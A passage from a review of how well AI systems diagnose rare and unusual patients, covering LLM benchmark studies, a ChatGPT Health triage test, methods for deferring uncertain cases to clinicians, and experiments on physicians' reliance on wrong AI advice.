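The Bactrim patient would pose another problem for Exomiser and liteOdyssey, which look for inherited diseases, because she was reacting to an antibiotic. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* puts the share of rare diseases with a genetic cause at 70–80%, so good results on genetic cases leave the other 20–30% untested. A general chatbot might well have suggested the drug as the cause if someone had mentioned her acne prescription.

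### How long human diagnosis takes

Without these systems, patients often wait years for a diagnosis. *ChatGPT in precision medicine* gives an average delay of five years in Europe and six to seven in the United States, and *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* gives four to eight years. With delays this long, a tool that usually lists the right disease in its top five looks very attractive, even if it is often wrong.

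But the European survey by Faye and colleagues showed that a minority of patients with very long waits raises the average. Those patients are probably more like the ones in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, for whom liteOdyssey added least, than like published textbook cases. A system could therefore get most published cases right and still shorten the average delay only slightly.

Accuracy figures also don't measure time saved. Every test described so far starts with a patient whom someone already suspects of having a rare disease, and with the relevant signs already listed. In practice, much of the delay in diagnosis may come earlier, while each doctor treats one symptom and nobody connects them.

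*RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this earlier stage. It uses several LLMs to search a hospital's entire health records for patients who might have an undiagnosed rare disease and could benefit from genetic sequencing. If it works, it could help people no doctor has thought to refer, though it would depend on what the records contain.

### Questions that block the usual answer

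Leading models did much worse on exam questions when the correct answer was replaced with "none of the other answers", even though, according to Handler, the questions still required the same clinical reasoning. This suggests that the models had partly relied on matching each question to a familiar answer, and picked the next most familiar one when that answer was missing.

The altered questions may be harder for people too. Unless doctors are sure of the diagnosis, they have to rule out every listed option to conclude that the right one is missing. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model can't reason, although some drops were large given that the medical content of the questions hadn't changed.

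Handler writes that models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged. Handler adds that, on tests of reasoning under uncertainty, they performed more like medical students than experienced physicians and tended to commit strongly to one answer even when the case was ambiguous. This is dangerous with an unusual patient because the first few symptoms often point to something common.

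All three experiments were published in 2025, so none of them tested a model from 2026. They are still useful because the field relies heavily on ordinary exam questions. Handler cites a review of more than 500 studies, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and 5% used data from real patients.

### The 80% failure rate

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in April 2026, Rao, Esmail and colleagues from Mass General Brigham tested 21 models. They found that the models failed at differential diagnosis, the early list of possible explanations, often more than 80% of the time. The newest models were GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro (both November 2025), and Gemini 3.0 Flash (December 2025).

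The researchers gave each model 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, presenting the information in stages. At each stage, the model answered questions with several correct options. The researchers ran each model through every case three times, and medical students checked the answers against the manual's key.

An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. This rule is very strict when the list is long. If a model judges each of eight options correctly 82% of the time, independently, it will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.82⁸) and fail about 80% of the time.

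The same models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. The apparent conflict with the headline comes from the scoring. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, according to the paper's statistical model. That gap is still a weakness, and it appeared in nearly all the models. Mass General Brigham reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information.

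Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on a single answer too early. Their scoring alone can't show this, because a model failed whether it listed too many possibilities or too few. They also didn't test doctors, so nobody knows how often a good physician would fail under the same rule.

The study also provides little evidence about rare diseases, and its setup limited the models' performance. The researchers turned off web search and, where a model allowed it, reasoning. Systems such as DeepRare depend on both. However, the cases were public, so some models may have been trained on them, which would make the results too favourable.

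The study does matter for unusual patients because of the stage of diagnosis it examines. A rare disease has to be on the early list of possible diagnoses before anyone orders the test that would confirm it. A model that can name the disease only after seeing the test results is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know which test to order.

### Emergencies that look mild

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had put 960 questions to the service, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The questions described 30 clinical situations, with and without test results and examination findings, and varied details such as the patient's race and what friends had said. The service had to recommend staying at home,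 seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). Those responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the service made no such error in 128 responses.

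The asthma patient had used his inhaler four times without relief, and in one version his carbon dioxide was slightly raised. The service correctly described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but then played it down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Asthma is common, so unfamiliarity with a rare disease can't explain the error. The danger was that he would get worse, while his symptoms and test results still looked like those of a moderate attack.

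Extra information didn't reliably help. Adding test results and examination findings raised accuracy from 55% to 78% across the cases with a single correct answer. The gain came mostly from correctly reassuring people who were not very ill. In the two emergencies, errors rose from 15 of 32 responses to 18 of 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A clearer example concerns a 27-year-old with thoughts of taking an overdose. ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide.

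Comments from friends or family also affected advice, but only in borderline cases where doctors could reasonably choose either of two levels of urgency. The share of recommendations that changed rose from 3% to 13%, and nearly all the new recommendations were still medically acceptable.

Three of the researchers, all physicians, set the correct answers and agreed closely, but no outside doctors took the test for comparison. The service also had to pick one of four categories. In an ordinary conversation, it might have told the asthma patient to go to hospital if he got worse. The service might do worse with real users, who leave out symptoms and don't know their carbon dioxide level.

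*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* reports more encouraging results. ChatGPT and Gemini both sent all five emergencies to hospital, while the online symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service missed one, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye. But most of the five were well-known emergencies such as stroke and sepsis, the kind that ChatGPT Health also recognised.

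### What newer models have changed

The clearest improvement is in systems that can look things up. Two studies drew on the PhenoPacket Store, a collection of published cases. O1-preview ranked the right disease first 23.6% of the time in one study. GPT-5.4, released about a year and a half later, did so 59.6% of the time with liteOdyssey in the other.

Without liteOdyssey, GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the older model, which suggests that most of the progress on these cases came from the tools and the written procedure. The comparison doesn't rule out improvement in unaided models, because the two studies used different samples and scoring, and the second deliberately included diseases that are hard to find in catalogues.

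Early diagnosis has improved more slowly. In the Mass General Brigham study, newer models generally scored higher than older ones from the same company, and reasoning models did better than others, but differential diagnosis remained the weakest stage.

None of the studies described here used a model released after the first half of 2026. The altered exam questions are older, and the asthma result comes from testing one version of ChatGPT Health in one week of January. Ramaswamy and colleagues have published all their questions and the service's answers, so anybody can repeat the test on a newer model. But future models may train on those questions, which would make a better score less convincing unless researchers wrote new ones.

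## Can a system recognise a case it should not decide?

A prediction model always gives an answer, but developers can add a step that checks whether the answer should be used. If the answer fails the check, the system leaves the decision to a clinician, which engineers call deferral. The available checks catch many of a model's ordinary mistakes, but they are much less reliable for patients who differ in subtle ways from those the model was trained on.

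### Ambiguous evidence and missing experience

Statisticians call a model's uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from noisy or ambiguous evidence and would remain even with unlimited training data. They call it epistemic when it comes from having too few similar patients in the training data.

Suppose 1,000 training patients had the same symptoms and test results, and 600 of them had a bacterial infection. A prediction of 60% for the next such patient is as good as those inputs allow. More records won't improve it, though another blood test might. Now suppose the model also predicts 60% for a patient who resembles nobody in the training data. That prediction could change completely if the developers added 50 similar patients to the data. A doctor who sees only "60%" can't tell which situation applies.

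Zhu separates ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones in the task of outlining organs and tumours. If several outlines are plausible, the system should show the disagreement or ask the doctor a specific question. If the case lies outside the range in which developers validated the system, that is a reason to consider sending it to a doctor, but the model may still be right. A system that defers only when a case is unusual will interrupt doctors for odd but easy cases and let through confident errors on familiar but difficult ones.

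### A confidence threshold

The simplest check uses the probability the model gives to its top diagnosis. For example, the system might accept the diagnosis if the probability is at least 90% and defer otherwise. A hospital can add this check to a finished product without retraining the model, if the product reveals its probabilities.

Having a system decline cases when its confidence falls below a threshold works fairly well for ordinary mistakes. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) write that neural networks are good at identifying their more reliable predictions, and that more elaborate methods have not consistently done better than a single network's confidence. Developers can choose the threshold so that accuracy on the accepted cases will very probably exceed a target, but this requires enough test cases above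 the threshold. As Mehrtens and colleagues raised the threshold, the accuracy they could guarantee eventually fell because too few cases were left to measure it.

A confidence threshold fails when the system is highly confident on unfamiliar cases. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled an instrument in familiar footage as a grasper, but 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. A threshold between those figures would tend to defer the familiar images and accept the unfamiliar ones.

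### Disagreement among models

Developers can also train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions for a patient. Dropout, which takes less computing, runs one network several times and switches off a random part of it each time. Both methods give an average prediction and a measure of how much the predictions vary.

The spread of predictions across several models provides information that a single probability does not. If five models all give a 60% risk of infection, the evidence is probably ambiguous. If they give 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%, the average is still 60%, but the training data evidently did not determine how to assess such a patient.

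Models with the same training data can make the same mistake. Five models that had learned only infection and trauma as causes of ARDS might all choose infection for the Bactrim patient, and their agreement would look like good evidence that the diagnosis was right. In tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, dropout was no better than a single network's confidence at detecting subtly unfamiliar images. They did not test ensembles of separately trained networks.

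### Distance from the training data

A third approach ignores the model's answer and measures how far the patient is from the training patients. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is a list of numbers that describes the patient, often taken from inside the network, and μ is the average list for training patients with a given diagnosis. Σ describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The system calculates the distance from z to each diagnosis's average and defers if the nearest one is too far.

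Suppose two measurements usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5 from the average patient. A patient who is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of about 6.7, although neither result is remarkable alone. The measure could help identify someone like the Bactrim patient, whose failing lungs and negative cultures are each common in hospital but were unusual together.

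The result depends on which numbers go into z. The gallbladder network had learned to respond to instruments, so its internal numbers contained little information about smoke in the background, and the distance measure detected smoky images poorly. A network trained to find one disease may likewise discard the signs of another.

### Obvious and subtle anomalies

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 anomaly detectors on surgical videos, images of tumour samples and brain MRI scans. Networks had to spot dividing cells in the tumour samples and distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people in the MRI scans. Subtle anomalies included cells from a different cancer, instruments from other operations and brains with a stroke or a tumour. Obvious ones included images of bowel polyps in place of gallbladder surgery, and scans of the heart or abdomen in place of the brain.

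The table gives each detector's AUROC for ranking unfamiliar images as more unusual than familiar ones:

| Detector | Cells: subtle | Cells: obvious | Surgery: subtle | Surgery: obvious | Brain: subtle | Brain: obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Dropout | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Distance, one late layer | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
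| Distance, all layers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network's confidence was little better than guessing at detecting subtle anomalies. It did worse than guessing on the obvious surgical ones, because the network tended to be more confident about polyps and eye operations than about the surgery it was trained on.

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the apparent solution in the last row may be misleading. The method needs examples of unfamiliar images during its setup, and nobody has those for a disease that hasn't appeared yet. It also uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so much of its success comes from detecting differences in equipment. Its performance dropped sharply in the test closest to a rare disease in a familiar hospital, where only the type of cell changed and the scanner and institution stayed the same.

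A detector that is good at spotting unfamiliar images may still be poor at choosing which predictions to withhold. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) tested both abilities on fetal ultrasound images. Networks trained to identify the scanner were better at detecting unfamiliar images. But when the task was to name the anatomical view, uncertainty from networks trained on that task was generally a better guide to when to abstain.

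Detectors designed for one kind of prediction may also not work for another. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested models that predict cancer survival from CT scans. Changes in scanner settings made the predictions notably worse, and standard detectors designed for classification could fail to detect those changes.

Systems that classify written records can also meet cases that fit none of their categories. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models plausible descriptions of complaints, such as migraine, that matched none of the six categories available. Ideally, a model would rate all six equally likely, giving an entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) of 2.58 bits. The models' ordinary scores gave 1.0 to 2.1 bits, so the models still favoured some categories. One of the study's own methods reached about 2.5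 bits with all four models tested.

That result is encouraging because the descriptions were medically sensible, which made the anomaly subtle. However, a vague description of a familiar complaint could also produce high entropy, so the measure does not distinguish an ambiguous case from an unfamiliar one. The test also used written descriptions, not the laboratory results and codes that a sepsis score relies on.

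Many developers don't report testing whether their systems can recognise cases they should not decide. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026) found that studies in its field report accuracy and AUROC far more often than calibration, and that work on uncertainty and abstention is largely absent. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that models that interpret medical images and text together rarely abstain where it matters clinically.

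### How many flags are right?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar patients are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients are unfamiliar to a model, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 585 patients, of whom 90 (15%) are unfamiliar, and misses 10. Reviewing 585 patients is much less work than reviewing 10,000, so the detector could still be worthwhile. But clinicians would find nothing unfamiliar about most of the patients it sent them. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false flags to 99, and almost half of the flags would be correct.

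A sensitivity of 90% is also optimistic for subtle anomalies. Gutbrod and colleagues measured the share of unfamiliar images that each detector wrongly accepted when it was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The average was 92% for detectors based on confidence, 51% for those based on distance in one late layer, and 12% for those based on distance in all layers. In the example, these detectors would flag about 8, 49 and 88 of the 100 unfamiliar patients, respectively, and each would also wrongly flag 495 familiar patients.

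AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar patients are, so it can be high even when most flags are wrong. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flags that are correct, is particularly informative when such cases are rare.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true diagnosis. It requires a trained model and some calibration patients who have known diagnoses and were not in the training data.

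In a simple version, the software gives each calibration patient a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If that threshold is 0.85, the software lists every diagnosis for a new patient with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives sepsis 60%, pneumonia 25%, trauma 10% and a drug reaction 5%, the set is sepsis and pneumonia.

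The guarantee is:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Y is the true diagnosis, C(X) is the set for a patient with record X, and α is the accepted error rate, here 10%. The guarantee holds for any model, although a poor one will tend to produce long lists. It requires the calibration patients and the new patients to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix.

The 90% coverage is an average over all patients, so a method can reach it while failing every patient with a rare disease. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 9,000 of the other 9,900 patients and for none of these 100, coverage is exactly 90%. A disease that is missing from the model's categories can never appear in a set.

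Mehrtens and colleagues applied the method to photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but it was higher than necessary for ordinary moles and too low for the other six conditions, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

The guarantee also breaks when the mix of patients or the equipment changes. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated a cancer detector on tissue images from three hospitals, and its coverage fell short at two others. Recalibrating it with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage, but every new site would need its own labelled images. The guarantee can also break when some diagnoses become more or less common.

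The guarantee does not apply separately to sets with one diagnosis, so it does not justify accepting those sets and deferring the rest. For a test with two possible answers, a system could return both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. Coverage would be 90%, but every single-answer set would be wrong. This is an extreme case, and in practice single-answer sets tend to be more accurate than others. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend choosing a confidence threshold directly to select reliable predictions.

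### Guarantees for each subgroup

Developers can instead set a separate threshold for each diagnosis. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes this version, known as Mondrian conformal prediction:

q_y = the ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest score among the n_y calibration patients with diagnosis y

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α

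The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. A diagnosis y goes into a patient's set if its score is no higher than q_y. In the example above, the sets should now include the true diagnosis for at least 90 of the 100 rare patients on average. However, the rare disease will usually appear in more of the common patients' sets as well.

With a 90% target and eight calibration cases of the disease, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist. The only way to keep the guarantee is to include the disease in every patient's prediction set, which gives a doctor no useful information. The formula needs at least nine cases, and even nine are too few for reliable coverage.

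Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, so a single sample can give lower coverage. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue. With 10 calibration images, 19% of calibrations gave less than 85% coverage. Theory predicts about 20%, because the threshold is then the highest of the 10 scores, and coverage falls below 85% if all 10 come from the lowest 85% of scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰. A hospital that calibrates once with a bad sample will keep the poor coverage until it recalibrates.

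The shortfall disappeared with 200 calibration images. For a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000, finding 200 cases would take the records of about 400,000 people, in addition to those needed for training and testing.

Guarantees for combinations of features require even more data. Two sexes, four age bands and three skin types make 24 groups per diagnosis, so 200 cases in each group would require 4,800 patients with that diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that anyone with that much data might do better to use it to improve the model.

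*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a compromise that sets a target for average coverage across diagnoses, which gives rare diagnoses more weight than an average across patients would. But this average can also hide failures. If 18 of 20 equally weighted diagnoses had full coverage and two had none, the average would still be 90%.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) states that no method can guarantee the right coverage for every possible kind of patient. To look for failures without naming the groups in advance, the paper proposes training a second model to predict which patients' sets of possible diagnoses will miss the true one. If this model predicts misses better than a constant 10%, the target miss rate, then coverage differs from the target for some identifiable kind of patient. The second model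 also has to learn from examples, so it could miss a very rare group.

### Learning when to defer

All these methods look only at the model. Learned deferral also takes account of the clinician. A second model, the router, estimates who is more likely to be right about a given patient, and the system defers if:

P(clinician right | x) − cost of deferral > P(model right | x)

A router can decide whether the model or a clinician should handle each case. It defers to the clinician when the clinician's probability of being right exceeds the model's by more than a set margin, which accounts for the clinician's time. The system may therefore keep an unusual patient's case or defer a familiar one. To train the router, developers need past cases with the model's output, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. They have few such cases for rare patients, so the router can easily misjudge whether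 the model or the clinician would do better on them.

An early medical example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) proposed with Google Research and tested in what it called a "hypothetical medical setting". On past British breast-screening cases, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same false-negative rate and with 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI products. CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence scores and does not examine the image. It can correct for scores at which the AI is often wrong, but it can't distinguish an unfamiliar scan from a familiar one with the same score.

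Researchers often simulate the human readers in such tests, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI assistance 92.3%. Ordinary learned deferral, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, also scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the system could also choose a radiologist with AI assistance, it deferred 38% of cases and accuracy rose to 97.5%.

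We can learn little about unusual patients from this gain. A router that received only the name of the finding, such as a fracture, also scored 97.5%, and adding information from the X-ray did not improve the best router. A router with only the finding's name cannot tell patients apart, so it can only pick the best reader for each type of finding. The three readers' averages are within half a point of each other, so this could add five points only if their strengths were very different. The result needs repeating on more data, because Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings into one, and their two larger data sets used simulated AI output and assistance.

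In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays to see which patients get deferred to a human. Collapsed lungs made up 3% of the training images. When the systems deferred 10% of all cases, they included between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. These rare cases were about four times as likely as the average case to reach a human, which is what a hospital would want, but the software still decided more than half of them.

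A deferral helps only if the clinician then gets the case right. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a study in which clinicians did worse when they were told that a model had abstained than when they had no model at all.

### Routing prostate scans

Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, describe how a hospital could use a model that defers some cases to a radiologist. The model uses a prostate MRI scan and some clinical information to sort patients into three groups. If it is highly confident that a patient has no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Scans that it rates as negative but is less confident about go to a radiologist, as do scans that show likely cancer.

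The design relies on a confidence threshold, but only to rule cancer out. A radiologist will therefore see a scan if the model confidently mistakes harmless tissue for cancer, but won't routinely see one if it confidently misses a cancer. In a riskier version simulated for breast screening, the software also recalls suspicious cases without a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that this version reduced radiologists' workload by 62.6% with no meaningful loss of sensitivity. For prostate MRI, Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5% reduction from filtering out straightforward negative scans.

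Several safeguards don't depend on the model's confidence. Scans with missing sequences, poor quality or artefacts go to manual review. Staff can send any patient to a radiologist, for example when new clinical information raises suspicion. If the model turns out to miss cancers with a particular scanner setting, the hospital can stop automatic rule-outs for that setting. These rules could catch unfamiliar equipment and bad images even when the model is confident. A rare cancer on a good-quality scan would get past all these safeguards unless somebody had another reason to worry.

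Radiologists would also check a random sample of the scans the system had ruled out. Shojaei and colleagues don't specify a proportion, and their paper is a legal analysis with no performance data. Suppose the system rules out 1,000 patients and misses five cancers. A 5% sample would include 50 scans and have about a 23% chance of containing at least one of the five. Over many thousands of patients, such checks could show that the system misses too many cancers, but they would catch few of the missed cancers in time to help those patients. Urologists and pathologists who later find a cancer can report it, which would help the hospital correct the system for future patients.

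## Do physicians notice when the system is wrong?

If a system doesn't defer an unusual case, the clinician sees an output that looks like any other and has to notice any error unaided. In experiments, physicians reject some wrong recommendations but follow many others, and few notice when a system has stopped working properly. They also reject some correct advice. Researchers have tried several remedies, and the best trial result so far comes from warning physicians about individual answers.

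### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The Bactrim patient's physicians would have made an omission error if they had taken the lack of an alert as reassurance.

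Anchoring is a related problem. People who see an answer early tend to judge later evidence by how well it fits that answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that an AI's output can become an anchor. A radiologist who has anchored on "no abnormality" may explain away a shadow even after looking carefully at the scan, whereas one with automation bias may not look hard enough.

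Clinicians can also make the opposite error and ignore good advice. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, 20 radiologists recommended follow-up for seven patients with lung nodules before and after seeing an AI's results. They changed their recommendation in only 12 of 140 assessments. Seven of the changes corrected a mistake and one introduced one, but 40 of the final recommendations were wrong.

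How much clinicians rely on AI seems to depend on who they are and what they are judging. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted the incorrect ones less than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI, and more on its correct advice than on its incorrect advice. The dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty, so they were probably better able to check the AI's answers.

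### A system that got steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice a system breaking down. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, which the researchers said had been 96% accurate in validation.

The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that they were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

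Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case before they get advice.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and was below unassisted accuracy from the second block onwards. Unassisted accuracy, measured only in the group that judged first, held steady, so the recordings had not become harder.

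Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants could answer correctly only by overriding the AI. They therefore overrode 58% of these recommendations and accepted the other 42%. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten and participants were right only about eight times out of ten, so they must also have rejected at least 9% of its correct answers.

Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

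The early decline would have been hard to spot. A physician who is right 80% of the time on her own should disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings, four of the second ten and five of the third. But she should disagree on eight of the last ten, which ought to stand out. The procedure, as Schlicker and colleagues describe it, gave participants no feedback, so when they disagreed with the AI, they knew only that either they or the AI had to be wrong.

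Many of them may have blamed themselves. In the group that judged first, participants lost confidence in their unassisted answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the system's.

In the last block, participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for that 13-point gap. This is good reason to doubt that judging first helped in this block, but not enough to conclude that it did harm. Still, some participants evidently abandoned a correct answer.

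Schlicker and colleagues list several limitations. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The system failed quickly and completely, whereas a real malfunction may be subtle or intermittent. The study can't show whether the wrong answers or the mismatched display produced the pattern in the last block. Participants couldn't examine a patient or check vital signs. The study found no difference between more and less experienced physicians, but it could easily have missed one because it included only 11 experienced physicians.

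The first block, which had one error in ten recommendations, is more like an edge case than the last block is, because the system is usually right and then fails on one patient. The published results are averages for each block, so they don't show how many participants caught that error.

### When recovery rates contradict the AI

Physicians might find errors more easily if they saw what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Participants imagined treating a rare disease, the fictitious Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug of unproven effectiveness.

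The physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because recovery rates were the same for both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

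| | Experiment 1: high | Experiment 1: low | Experiment 2: high | Experiment 2: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating by physicians | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |

The 105 physicians in the first experiment had a drug that worked, but on average each gave it to about ten fewer of the 30 patients with the "low" label. Because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points, about five fewer patients recovered per physician. The 118 physicians in the second experiment had a drug that didn't work, but they rated it as fairly effective for both groups, and more effective for the patients with the "high" label.

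The first result is easier to excuse than the second. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with the "high" label and 17 with the "low" label. Samples that small can't rule out a real difference of more than 25 percentage points in recovery, so a physician who trusted the AI had some reason to keep believing the label. In the second experiment, the average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, which didn't support a rating of 68, or even 47.

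But part of the second error has little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues point out that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients would recover anyway. The difference between the two ratings, about 20 points in both experiments, is a better measure of the labels' influence. It doesn't show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI, since no group received the same labels from a human expert or a printed guideline, which might have been just as persuasive.

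Vinas and colleagues also suggest that the physicians may have been behaving sensibly. Medicine trains doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease except what they learned from the AI and the results. That could justify following the label at first, but it doesn't explain the final ratings, in which the physicians judged patients whose results they had just seen.

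The experiment was highly artificial, with two possible decisions and no patient histories, and Vinas and colleagues had to take the participants' word that they were physicians. But it resembles an edge case in that a doctor facing a disease she has never seen also has little knowledge of her own to check the system against.

### Wrong advice about images

Wrong advice affects radiologists too, even though they are trained to read the scan themselves. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI that was set up to give wrong ratings for some of the images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that their accuracy was about 80% when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

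*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, another mammography experiment, had a similar result. The chance of a correct diagnosis was 78% when the AI's suggestion was correct, and the chance of an incorrect diagnosis was 72% when the suggestion was incorrect.

These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so they combine the harm of one with the benefit of the other. To measure the harm alone, researchers must compare how the same radiologists perform with wrong advice and with none. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, made that comparison. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 21% and 33%, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's results.

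False alarms also rose, from 51% to between 81% and 86%, when the AI reported an abnormality that wasn't there. The radiologists already got about half of those images wrong on their own, and a physician who would have made the same mistake without the AI can't be relied on to correct it.

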